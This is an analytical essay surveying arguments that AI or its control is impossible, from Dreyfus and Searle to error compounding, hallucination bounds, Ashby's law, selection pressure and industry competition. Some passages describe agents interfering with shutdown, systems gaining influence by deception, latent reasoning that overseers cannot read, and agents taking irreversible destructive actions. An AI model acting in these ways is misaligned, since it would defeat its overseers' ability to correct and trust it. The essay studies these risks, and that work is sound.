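He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it. He dismissed simulating it as impractical, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. The concession weakens his claim that computers are limited in principle, because if a simulated brain would behave like a real one, a digital computer can in principle do everything in the table.

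The 1965 paper attacked the single assumption that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), distinguished four assumptions that he thought AI researchers were treating as certain:

- **Biological:** the brain works with something like on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind processes information by following formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** formal rules can express all knowledge, whether or not people use such rules.
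- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which a program can represent on its own.

A machine doesn't have to work the way people do, so AI could succeed even if the biological and psychological assumptions were false. The case against building AI therefore depends mainly on the other two assumptions. Dreyfus argued that skill and common sense depend on habits, bodily abilities and shared practices that nobody can turn into a list of facts. For example, a person recognises a face or judges how close to stand to a stranger without consulting any rule.

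### Papert's reply

Papert, who was then working on perceptrons with Minsky, wrote a long and angry rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In it he separated three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs had already achieved.

Papert thought the claim about a limit was either vague or trivial. For example, a computer cannot draw a round square, but neither can a person. He thought impressive-sounding statements that people can respond to "infinite" or "indefinite" numbers of situations would, if made precise, be either obviously false or true by definition. He added that a limit would have no bearing on research unless someone could say where it was.

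Papert's most serious charge was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm would work. Dreyfus wrote, for example, as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can repeatedly halve it and find one name among a million in about twenty steps. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the time, without considering what a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

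Papert said that he was disputing Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions, and he was largely right about the arguments. But he was too confident that AI was not stagnating; researchers who tried to write down common sense did get stuck. He compared AI to aviation, in which engineers had moved on from building whole aeroplanes to solving specialised problems, and thought that outsiders mistook this maturity for a lack of progress.

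In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote that Minsky had hoped cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts would be enough. Minsky proposed data structures called frames, each of which described a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and listed what to expect. Neither frames nor similar schemes worked. Terry Winograd, whose program could obey orders about a simplified world of toy blocks, lost faith in the approach and began teaching computer science students the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, one of Hubert Dreyfus's main influences.

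### What training changes

Learned systems later succeeded where written rules had failed. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four fields that Dreyfus had surveyed and judged that neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. That exception is already out of date, since AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

These systems run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said could never handle non-formal tasks. He expected such tasks to require an entirely different kind of machine, and he quoted the engineer Claude Shannon, who had imagined a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities. Neural networks work in roughly this way, but as software. Turing's distinction between laws of behaviour and rules of conduct helps explain how. A network's program consists of exact rules for multiplying and adding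 numbers, which resemble laws of behaviour, but it contains no rule of conduct for recognising a face or translating a joke.

Dreyfus was therefore right that people could not write down enough rules, but wrong to conclude that digital computers could not acquire the abilities those rules were meant to provide. Training a network removes the need to write the knowledge down, but the network may not learn what people intended.

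Dreyfus and Dreyfus had anticipated this difficulty. They accepted that neural networks do not require a theory of every subject, but pointed out that a network must generalise, giving the same answer to new cases of the same type, and that people decide what counts as the same type. A network that gives an unexpected answer may have failed to learn the designer's definition, or it may have been using a different one. A designer can build in a suitable inductive bias, but they thought that such a network would lack the common sense to adapt to new contexts. They suggested that to generalise as people do, a network might need the size and structure of a brain, human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body.

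The brothers offered their suggestion as a possibility, not a proof, and language models are evidence against much of it. The models have no humanlike body, yet they usually interpret new requests in ways people find reasonable. They may have learned much of the human sense of similarity from text written by people with bodies and needs. The difficulty is more serious for control, because tests may not reveal that a system's definition of "harmful" differs slightly from its designers'.

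In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland tried to extend Dreyfus's case to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. To the reply that such networks had made the argument about unwritten knowledge obsolete, he answered that progress on particular tasks had brought AGI little closer, and that AGI was impossible in principle because computers are "not in the world": they have no body, childhood or culture. His judgement about progress describes AI in 2020 and cannot support a claim about all future systems. Anyone who makes the argument from the body must also explain why a machine could not learn the same things from people's experience, or from cameras and robots.

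Turing had already considered a machine without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education requires only some means of two-way communication. But Keller could touch things and move around, so her example shows that a learner can do without sight and hearing, not that it can do without a body.

### Minds as complex systems

A newer argument does not depend on whether people write the rules. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, agree with Dreyfus about rule-based AI but replace his appeal to Heidegger with one to mathematics. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

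1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to neural networks and to any software anyone might invent. They say that machines will never reach even the general intelligence of a crow, and they compare building AGI to building a perpetual motion machine. They accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but hold that no one can use mathematics to predict their behaviour from those laws. One reason is that a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two. Another is that averaging over space and time loses information about the system.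 The turbulent flow of a liquid is among their simpler examples.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, rejects the comparison with perpetual motion, which well-established laws of physics rule out. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable law or theorem against modelling the brain. They say they mean mathematical impossibility and give the halting problem as an example, but Turing proved that problem unsolvable by deriving a contradiction. Their evidence is a review of existing methods, which cannot rule out new ones, and the opinions of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that a book they cite as an authority on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and denies that they are incomprehensible.

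Rapaport also questions whether AGI requires emulation. An emulation reproduces a system's internal workings in detail, while a simulation in his sense only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. AGI may not need even a simulation, because human abilities vary and there is no standard brain to copy. A machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard human drivers don't meet. People manage with incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport thinks a machine that tried to take everything into account would be unable to act.

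Turing had made a related point about a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what answer the analyser will give when asked for the value of π. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55% chance of choosing 3.14, and a questioner would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Predicting one particular system is harder than behaving like a system of that kind, so Landgrebe and Smith's second premise is plausible only for a machine that has to predict a particular brain.

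Part of their case has already been tested in practice. Rapaport quotes their claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Within a few months of the book's publication, millions of people were talking to ChatGPT. Language models still make mistakes in conversation, but so do people, so the claim is true only if "appropriately" means something close to perfectly.

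The book, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, tells readers to relax because machines will not rule the world. Rapaport points out that a machine might fail to understand a pun, or respond badly in an emergency, and still rule the world. So even a sound argument against AGI would not show that less general machines are safe.

### Performance and understanding

Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, also concerns a machine that follows rules. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer following the same rules as a program has nothing the person lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.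 He thought the computer lacked intentionality, which Rapaport explains as the way thoughts are always about something.

Searle's Chinese room argument also applies to trained networks. The rulebook could contain a trained network's weights, and the person could do the arithmetic by hand, though one answer from a large language model would take many lifetimes. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, and would still not understand Chinese.

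No test of ability can settle this dispute, because Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as biological machines, but he argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument matters little for whether capable AI can be built or controlled. A machine that gave harmful instructions without understanding them would be just as dangerous as one that understood them.

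Claims about understanding can also imply claims about performance. In his reply to Landgrebe and Smith, Rapaport says that language models only appear to reason, revise their beliefs and make plans. He does not think these abilities are beyond computers, and suggests combining language models with older rule-based programs that have some of them. If a system cannot plan, it should fail at tasks that require planning, which researchers can test. If it succeeds, anyone who still denies that it is really planning is making a claim about understanding, like Searle's, rather than about what machines can do.

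## Limits claimed for language models

Landgrebe and Smith meant their argument to cover every possible machine. Other critics derive a limit from one feature of today's language models, such as writing one token at a time. These arguments often contain a valid proof, but they also rest on structural grounds, because the limit applies only to systems with that feature.

### Errors that accumulate

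Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that language models are doomed because they are autoregressive, meaning that each token they write becomes part of their next input. He applies the argument to control as well as ability, saying that the models cannot be made factual or non-toxic and "are not controllable", according to *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* in the trade publication PPC Land.

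LeCun, in posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, defines *e* as the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. If *e* is the same for every token and an answer never returns to the tree, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, this is about one in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when *e* is 0.01 and about every 700 when it is 0.001. LeCun concludes that training can reduce the problem but only a different design can eliminate it.

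Miranda accepts the algebra and questions three assumptions: that *e* is constant, that errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Changing any of the three can change the result enormously, as some invented cases show for an answer of 1,000 tokens:

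| How errors occur | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Every token has a 1% chance of a permanent error | 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004% |
| 1% of all tokens are wrong, but the errors all fall in one answer out of ten | 90% |
| Only 20 of the tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance | 0.99²⁰, or 82% |
| After an error, each further token has a 10% chance of putting it right | 91% |
| A checker catches every wrong token and allows three attempts | (1 − 0.01³)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9% |

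The fourth case uses a process Miranda suggested, which moves between two states, on track and off track. The chance of being on track, *x*, levels off when slips and recoveries balance, so 0.01*x* = 0.1(1 − *x*) and *x* = 10/11. After the first few dozen tokens, the length of the answer makes no difference to this chance. A model that corrects itself also violates independence, because what it writes after a mistake depends on the mistake.

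An answer succeeds here if it ends on track, even if some of its 1,000 tokens are mistakes. That is usually what a user wants, and it fits LeCun's definition, since an answer that includes a mistake and its correction can still be correct. This makes *e* the chance of a mistake that the model never repairs, which may be far smaller than the chance of a visible mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in quality by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so its result cannot show that correction fails.

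Errors that are not independent can also make accuracy fall faster than a constant error rate would predict, though the pattern varies by task. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had models repeat a simple operation many times and found this faster decline, with earlier steps affecting the error rate of later ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), however, cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text, and argues that the formula is imprecise for models that can look back at what they have written.

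People often add to LeCun's argument that models could learn to recover from their mistakes only by training on a huge collection of those mistakes with corrections, which nobody will ever write. Developers found another source of corrected mistakes in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the ones that end well, including those in which the model noticed and corrected an error.

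Checkers help most where they are reliable. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, so a model can discard a bad step and try again. The calculation in the table assumes each new attempt has a fresh chance of being right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* distinguishes errors that vary between attempts from gaps in knowledge, which produce similar errors each time. Retrying can fix a slip in arithmetic, but it won't supply a date the model never learned.

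Today's language models still mostly write token by token, as LeCun describes, but the assumption that errors are permanent fits them much less well, because they revise their work, run the code they write and read the error messages. Someone could keep the formula by inferring *e* from results. For example, a system that completes half its tasks of 100,000 tokens would have an *e* of about seven in a million. But the formula would then only restate the system's success rate, and it couldn't be used to predict results on other tasks unless *e* stayed the same.

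The formula applies better to some questions about control, where a single mistake may be impossible to undo. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a company's records cannot restore them, even if it notices its mistake. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance of completing ten million actions without harm is about one in 22,000. A checker still helps, but only if it intervenes before the action.

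### A fixed number of steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, as a result, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers in a single pass and stores numbers with limited precision (the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length).

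TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold units can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of units grows only polynomially. The units are essentially Rosenblatt's, but the circuits can have many layers instead of one. TC⁰ includes parity, which is hard for perceptrons.

Circuits of fixed depth, meaning a fixed number of layers, probably cannot solve the following puzzle for inputs of every length. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under one of them, and the input is a list of *n* swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". The task is to say where the ball ends up. A person can do this easily by following the ball, but that takes *n* steps in sequence. A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that if circuits of fixed depth could solve the puzzle for every *n*, they could solve every problem in a class called NC¹,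 which allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers doubt that fixed-depth circuits can do this, though nobody has disproved it. With four cups or fewer, a fixed depth is enough.

The limit applies to lists that can grow without end. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a network with enough layers could handle any list of realistic length in one pass, if training found the right weights. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve such problems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

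Writing down intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, avoids the limit without adding layers. After each swap, the model writes the ball's new position. To write the next one, it only has to read the last position and the next swap, which a shallow network can do. The text serves as memory, and every new token brings another full pass through the network. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, relates the number of written steps to what a transformer can compute, under some technical assumptions about its design:

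| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The original theorem assumes a single pass, so it still holds for each token but doesn't cover a system that writes thousands of tokens before answering, as most leading models are now built to do. With polynomially many steps, such a system faces only the limit that applies to any computer with polynomial time. Like the theorem on exclusive-or, these results concern what a model can represent, so they don't show that training will find suitable weights. Experiments are needed to show how well reasoning models use their written steps on long puzzles.

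The depth limit could even help people control a model. If a task requires more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some of them down, and overseers may be able to read them. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines when a transformer can succeed without its chain of thought. But the theorem does not require the written steps to be in plain language or to reveal the model's reasons. A developer could also add sequential steps by letting the network pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, one form of what *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls latent thought. These steps leave no text to read.

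### Proofs that models must state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that cited invented cases. Several theorems imply that hallucination is inevitable, but in different senses of the word.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, applies a diagonal construction to any family of models that a procedure can list. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something the first model does not output, the correct answer to the second as something neither of the first two models outputs, and so on. Each model therefore gets infinitely many questions wrong.

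The proof covers any computable system, trained or hand-written, and would cover people too if a computer could simulate them. However, its "correct answers" are whatever the construction requires and need not be facts about the world, and "I don't know" also counts as an error. The proof therefore does not show how often a model will say something false when people ask it questions.

### Facts seen only once

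Kalai and Vempala wanted to find the rate at which language models hallucinate. They point out that nearly all language models give every string some positive probability, so it is trivial that they will occasionally produce a false one. *Innovation* (2026) also separates the existence of hallucinations from their rate.

The argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random from everything people write on the subject, and 200 of these appear only once. If one of the 1,000 is removed at random, the chance that it does not appear among the other 999 is 200/1,000, or 20%. So there is about a 20% chance that the next person's birthday someone mentions is not in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

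Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, roughly, the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. A calibrated model has to produce unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and for any one person 364 of the 365 dates are false, so nearly all of these statements will be hallucinations. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms.

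The bound holds even if every statement in the training text is true. It gives no reason to expect a model to make false claims about facts that appear many times in that text, or about arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer. Fabricated references to well-known books and articles therefore need another explanation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions but may decline to answer some. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. They relate writing to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. A model can be turned into such a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability. If this judge errs on 10% of a set that is half valid and half invalid, the model will produce errors at least about 20%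 of the time, again apart from small terms and miscalibration. The analysis does not depend on transformers or on predicting the next word, so replacing the autoregressive design, as LeCun proposed, would not by itself remove the problem.

A miscalibrated model can avoid hallucinating. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated because its output would look nothing like ordinary text. The lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, so it doesn't rule out such a program.

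Learning to predict text, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration. Later training can teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%.

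### Why measured rates differ so much

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The test has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

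In the results available at the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Later that month the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Each rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a rate of 4% therefore gives a false answer to 1.6% of all questions.

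Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. A later version of the test removed the questions that had become too easy. On that version, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

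The rate can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* covered the test's first results, from November 2025, in which Google's best model had a rate of 88%.

The proof by Xu and colleagues is compatible with all of these figures, and would be with 0% too. In the proof, the correct answers are made up so that each model must fail on some of infinitely many questions, and a test of 3,000 ordinary questions may include none of those. A refusal also counts as a failure in the proof, while Artificial Analysis does not count it as a hallucination.

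The statistical bounds are compatible with the spread for a different reason. Facts that appear once in the training text, or never, help determine how many questions a model cannot answer. The hallucination rate depends on how the model responds to those questions, which a developer can influence through later training. Two models with the same knowledge gaps could have hallucination rates of 4% and 59%. Neither rate contradicts the bound on calibrated models, because a model that has learned to decline is no longer calibrated in the required sense.

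A low error rate alone does not make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would make no errors. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves a related trade-off in a setting like Gold's, where a learner sees only correct strings. For most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models cannot both avoid incorrect strings and cover the full range of correct ones. If the learner also sees examples labelled as incorrect, it can eventually do both. User feedback and later training supply such examples, but only for mistakes that someone has noticed.

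## Arguments that the situation makes control impossible

Developers have got around several limits of language models by changing how the models work. Such changes would not help if the obstacle to control lay outside the machine, in the gap between its abilities and its overseers' or in competition between the companies that build it.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby set out his law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator tries to keep an outcome steady while disturbances push it about, and variety is the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that the disturbances are four kinds of weather, the regulator's responses are the settings of a heater, and the outcome is the temperature of a room:

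| Weather | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 5°C | 10°C | 15°C | 20°C |
| Cold | 10°C | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C |
| Mild | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C |
| Warm | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C | 35°C |

With all four settings, the room can stay at 20°C in any weather. With only "off" and "low", it must have at least two temperatures, such as 10°C on freezing and cold days and 20°C on mild and warm ones. No temperature appears twice in a column, so each setting produces a given temperature in only one kind of weather. Two settings can therefore produce that temperature in at most two kinds of weather, so four kinds of weather lead to at least 4/2 = 2 temperatures. In general, if no outcome appears twice in a column, *r* disturbances and *c* responses lead to at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

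Ashby stressed that this is a fact about how anyone can fill in a table, so no new device could overturn it. The condition that no outcome repeats within a column, however, is an assumption about the situation. If thick walls made freezing days feel like cold ones indoors, and mild days like warm ones, two settings would be enough. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and includes it in the formula

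V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the reduction due to buffering.

### Regulators as models

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each state of the system it regulates. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. Suppose a temperature regulator sometimes chose "medium" and sometimes "high" in the same weather, producing two different temperatures. Favouring whichever temperature was already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.

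Such a regulator is a model only in a weak sense. A card that lists a heater setting for each kind of weather would count as one, and so would a heater stuck on one setting if that setting worked in all weather. Conant and Ashby add that more complicated regulators can do just as well without being models. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that overseers need a detailed copy of an AI's workings.

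### From complexity to loss of control

A common argument is that people could not control a superintelligence because it would have more variety than they do, and a regulator needs as much variety as what it regulates. This requirement holds only if people want to control everything. Ashby thought that the size of a system mattered less than the variety of the disturbances, which is often lower than it looks because the disturbances are related. A regulator with too little capacity can also choose what to control. For example, an ecologist might prevent outbreaks of a disease without stopping it from spreading.

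Similarly, to prevent disasters, people do not need to determine every sentence an AI writes. If switching the machine off led to the same safe outcome whatever it was about to do, that single response would deal with any number of disturbances. But the switch has to work, and someone has to know when to use it. The shutdown theorems give reasons why a capable agent might interfere with shutdown.

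People can also use tools. In one of Ashby's examples, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but they may manage it by maintaining air conditioners. In another, a water bath needs 36,500 corrections a year, each a choice between heating and cooling. If building a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such choices, the thermostat multiplies its builder's capacity about 36 times. A regulator can therefore build another with more capacity than its own. The builder must still be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one, which is easy for a thermostat, since a thermometer can check it, but much harder for an AI that supervises other AIs.

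Ashby's measure also differs from what people usually mean by control. He calculated that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", yet that was enough to take the country to war. Overseers who score low on Ashby's measure might likewise still decide the questions that matter most to them.

Conant and Ashby describe a limit that is harder to avoid. A regulator that acts only after something has gone wrong can never be perfect, because the error has to happen first. This is acceptable in a heating system, but if the first error would be a catastrophe, overseers would have to recognise its causes in advance to prevent it.

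### Selection without a breeder

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will work against people. AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones because developers copy what succeeded, and some spread more than others, which is enough for natural selection to occur. Hendrycks adds that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that gain influence, if necessary by deception, over systems that put people first.

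The three conditions do not determine which traits spread. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made dogs friendlier to people than wolves are. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on the premise about competition, which is meant to show that developers will not be free to choose traits as breeders do. Rules that kept unsafe systems off the market would change which traits selection favours. Those rules would need good tests, because a poor test may favour systems that only look safe.

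Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen draw a stronger conclusion from a similar process. They argue that self-sustaining AI would eventually cause human extinction, whatever goals its designers gave it:

1. The machinery produces and maintains all its own parts without human help.
2. The parts vary, and some happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last or to be copied.
3. Those parts become more common, so the surroundings gradually come to suit the machinery.
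4. Conditions that suit machinery are often deadly to people, who need air and a narrow range of temperatures and pressures.
5. No control system can detect and correct all these effects, because it can track only a tiny fraction of the machinery's physical interactions with the world.

One weakness in the fourth step is that a machine that can survive without oxygen has no need to remove it, although making more machines might still pollute the air. The fifth step has the same flaw as the argument from Ashby's law, because a controller would need to correct only the effects that build up into a threat. Some of these, such as a fall in oxygen, are easy to measure. The argument also gives no date for what it concludes will happen "eventually", and digital copying with error correction could make the process extremely slow.

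Ellen's comparison with aeroplanes suggests how to prevent the process from starting. People build aeroplanes and can reject designs that harm them. They could do the same with AI as long as it depended on factories and mines that people ran. Ellen expects companies to give up that safeguard as they automate more of their work.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. In such systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

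Adding safety devices can make a system less safe, because the devices add interactions. Perrow also argued that people on the spot need to be free to improvise when they face unforeseen interactions but need to follow drilled responses set from above when trouble spreads fast, and that an organisation cannot fully provide both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which combined both kinds of organisation and ran for long periods with few serious accidents. Perrow could reply that rare accidents are still inevitable. But inevitable accidents would make control impossible only if one of them were impossible to recover from, which is a separate claim about how much damage an AI system could do.

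Engineers can also separate the parts of a system or slow it down. Ashby noted that regulation is possible because most things have little effect on each other. Turning a page, for example, doesn't change the lights. AI agents that act on each other's output within seconds lack this protection. Developers could restore some of it by adding delays and requiring human approval, but this would make the service slower.

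### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could lose control gradually, without an accident or a machine that seeks power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, they would need people less. Governments funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they need less from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. People who lost influence in one area would find it harder to keep in others, because wealthy institutions can shape both laws and opinions. The result would resemble what Yampolskiy calls delegated control, except that nobody would have chosen it.

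People would still own property and vote, however, and AI systems that served them faithfully could warn them and bargain for them. This objection is serious because such influence does not depend on anyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it is enough. Even if every system obeyed its owner, competition between owners might produce a result none of them wanted, and people who owned no AI would have little to bargain with. Wider ownership of AI, or laws that reserve certain decisions for people, would remove part of the problem. The process is gradual, so there should be time for such measures, but people would have to adopt them while they still had the influence to do so.

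### Competition between developers

Competition is a premise in most of these arguments, so much depends on how tightly it binds developers. Suppose that companies A and B each choose between being careful and hurrying. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains 1 by hurrying whatever B does, and B gains 1 by hurrying whatever A does. So both hurry and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both took care. A penalty of more than 1 for hurrying, or a reward of more than 1 for care, would make care the better choice for each of them.

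Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such rewards already exist. As Anthropic's chief executive, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead makes its rivals race towards superintelligence too.

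Events in late 2026 tested the argument from competition. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight later that month.

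On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* disclosed that OpenAI had also acted alone in September, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

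These decisions refute the strictest version of the argument, that competition prevents any developer from slowing down unless its rivals do. They also suggest that caution hurts developers more in some cases than in others. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

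But the delay may achieve very little. Anthropic is holding back one training run while the rest of its research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

Waiting periods before developers use a new model for AI research would have more effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The group expects this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would add about two months. All these figures are uncertain, but Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.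 No American company could slow down for that long on its own, because Chinese developers would overtake it long before then.

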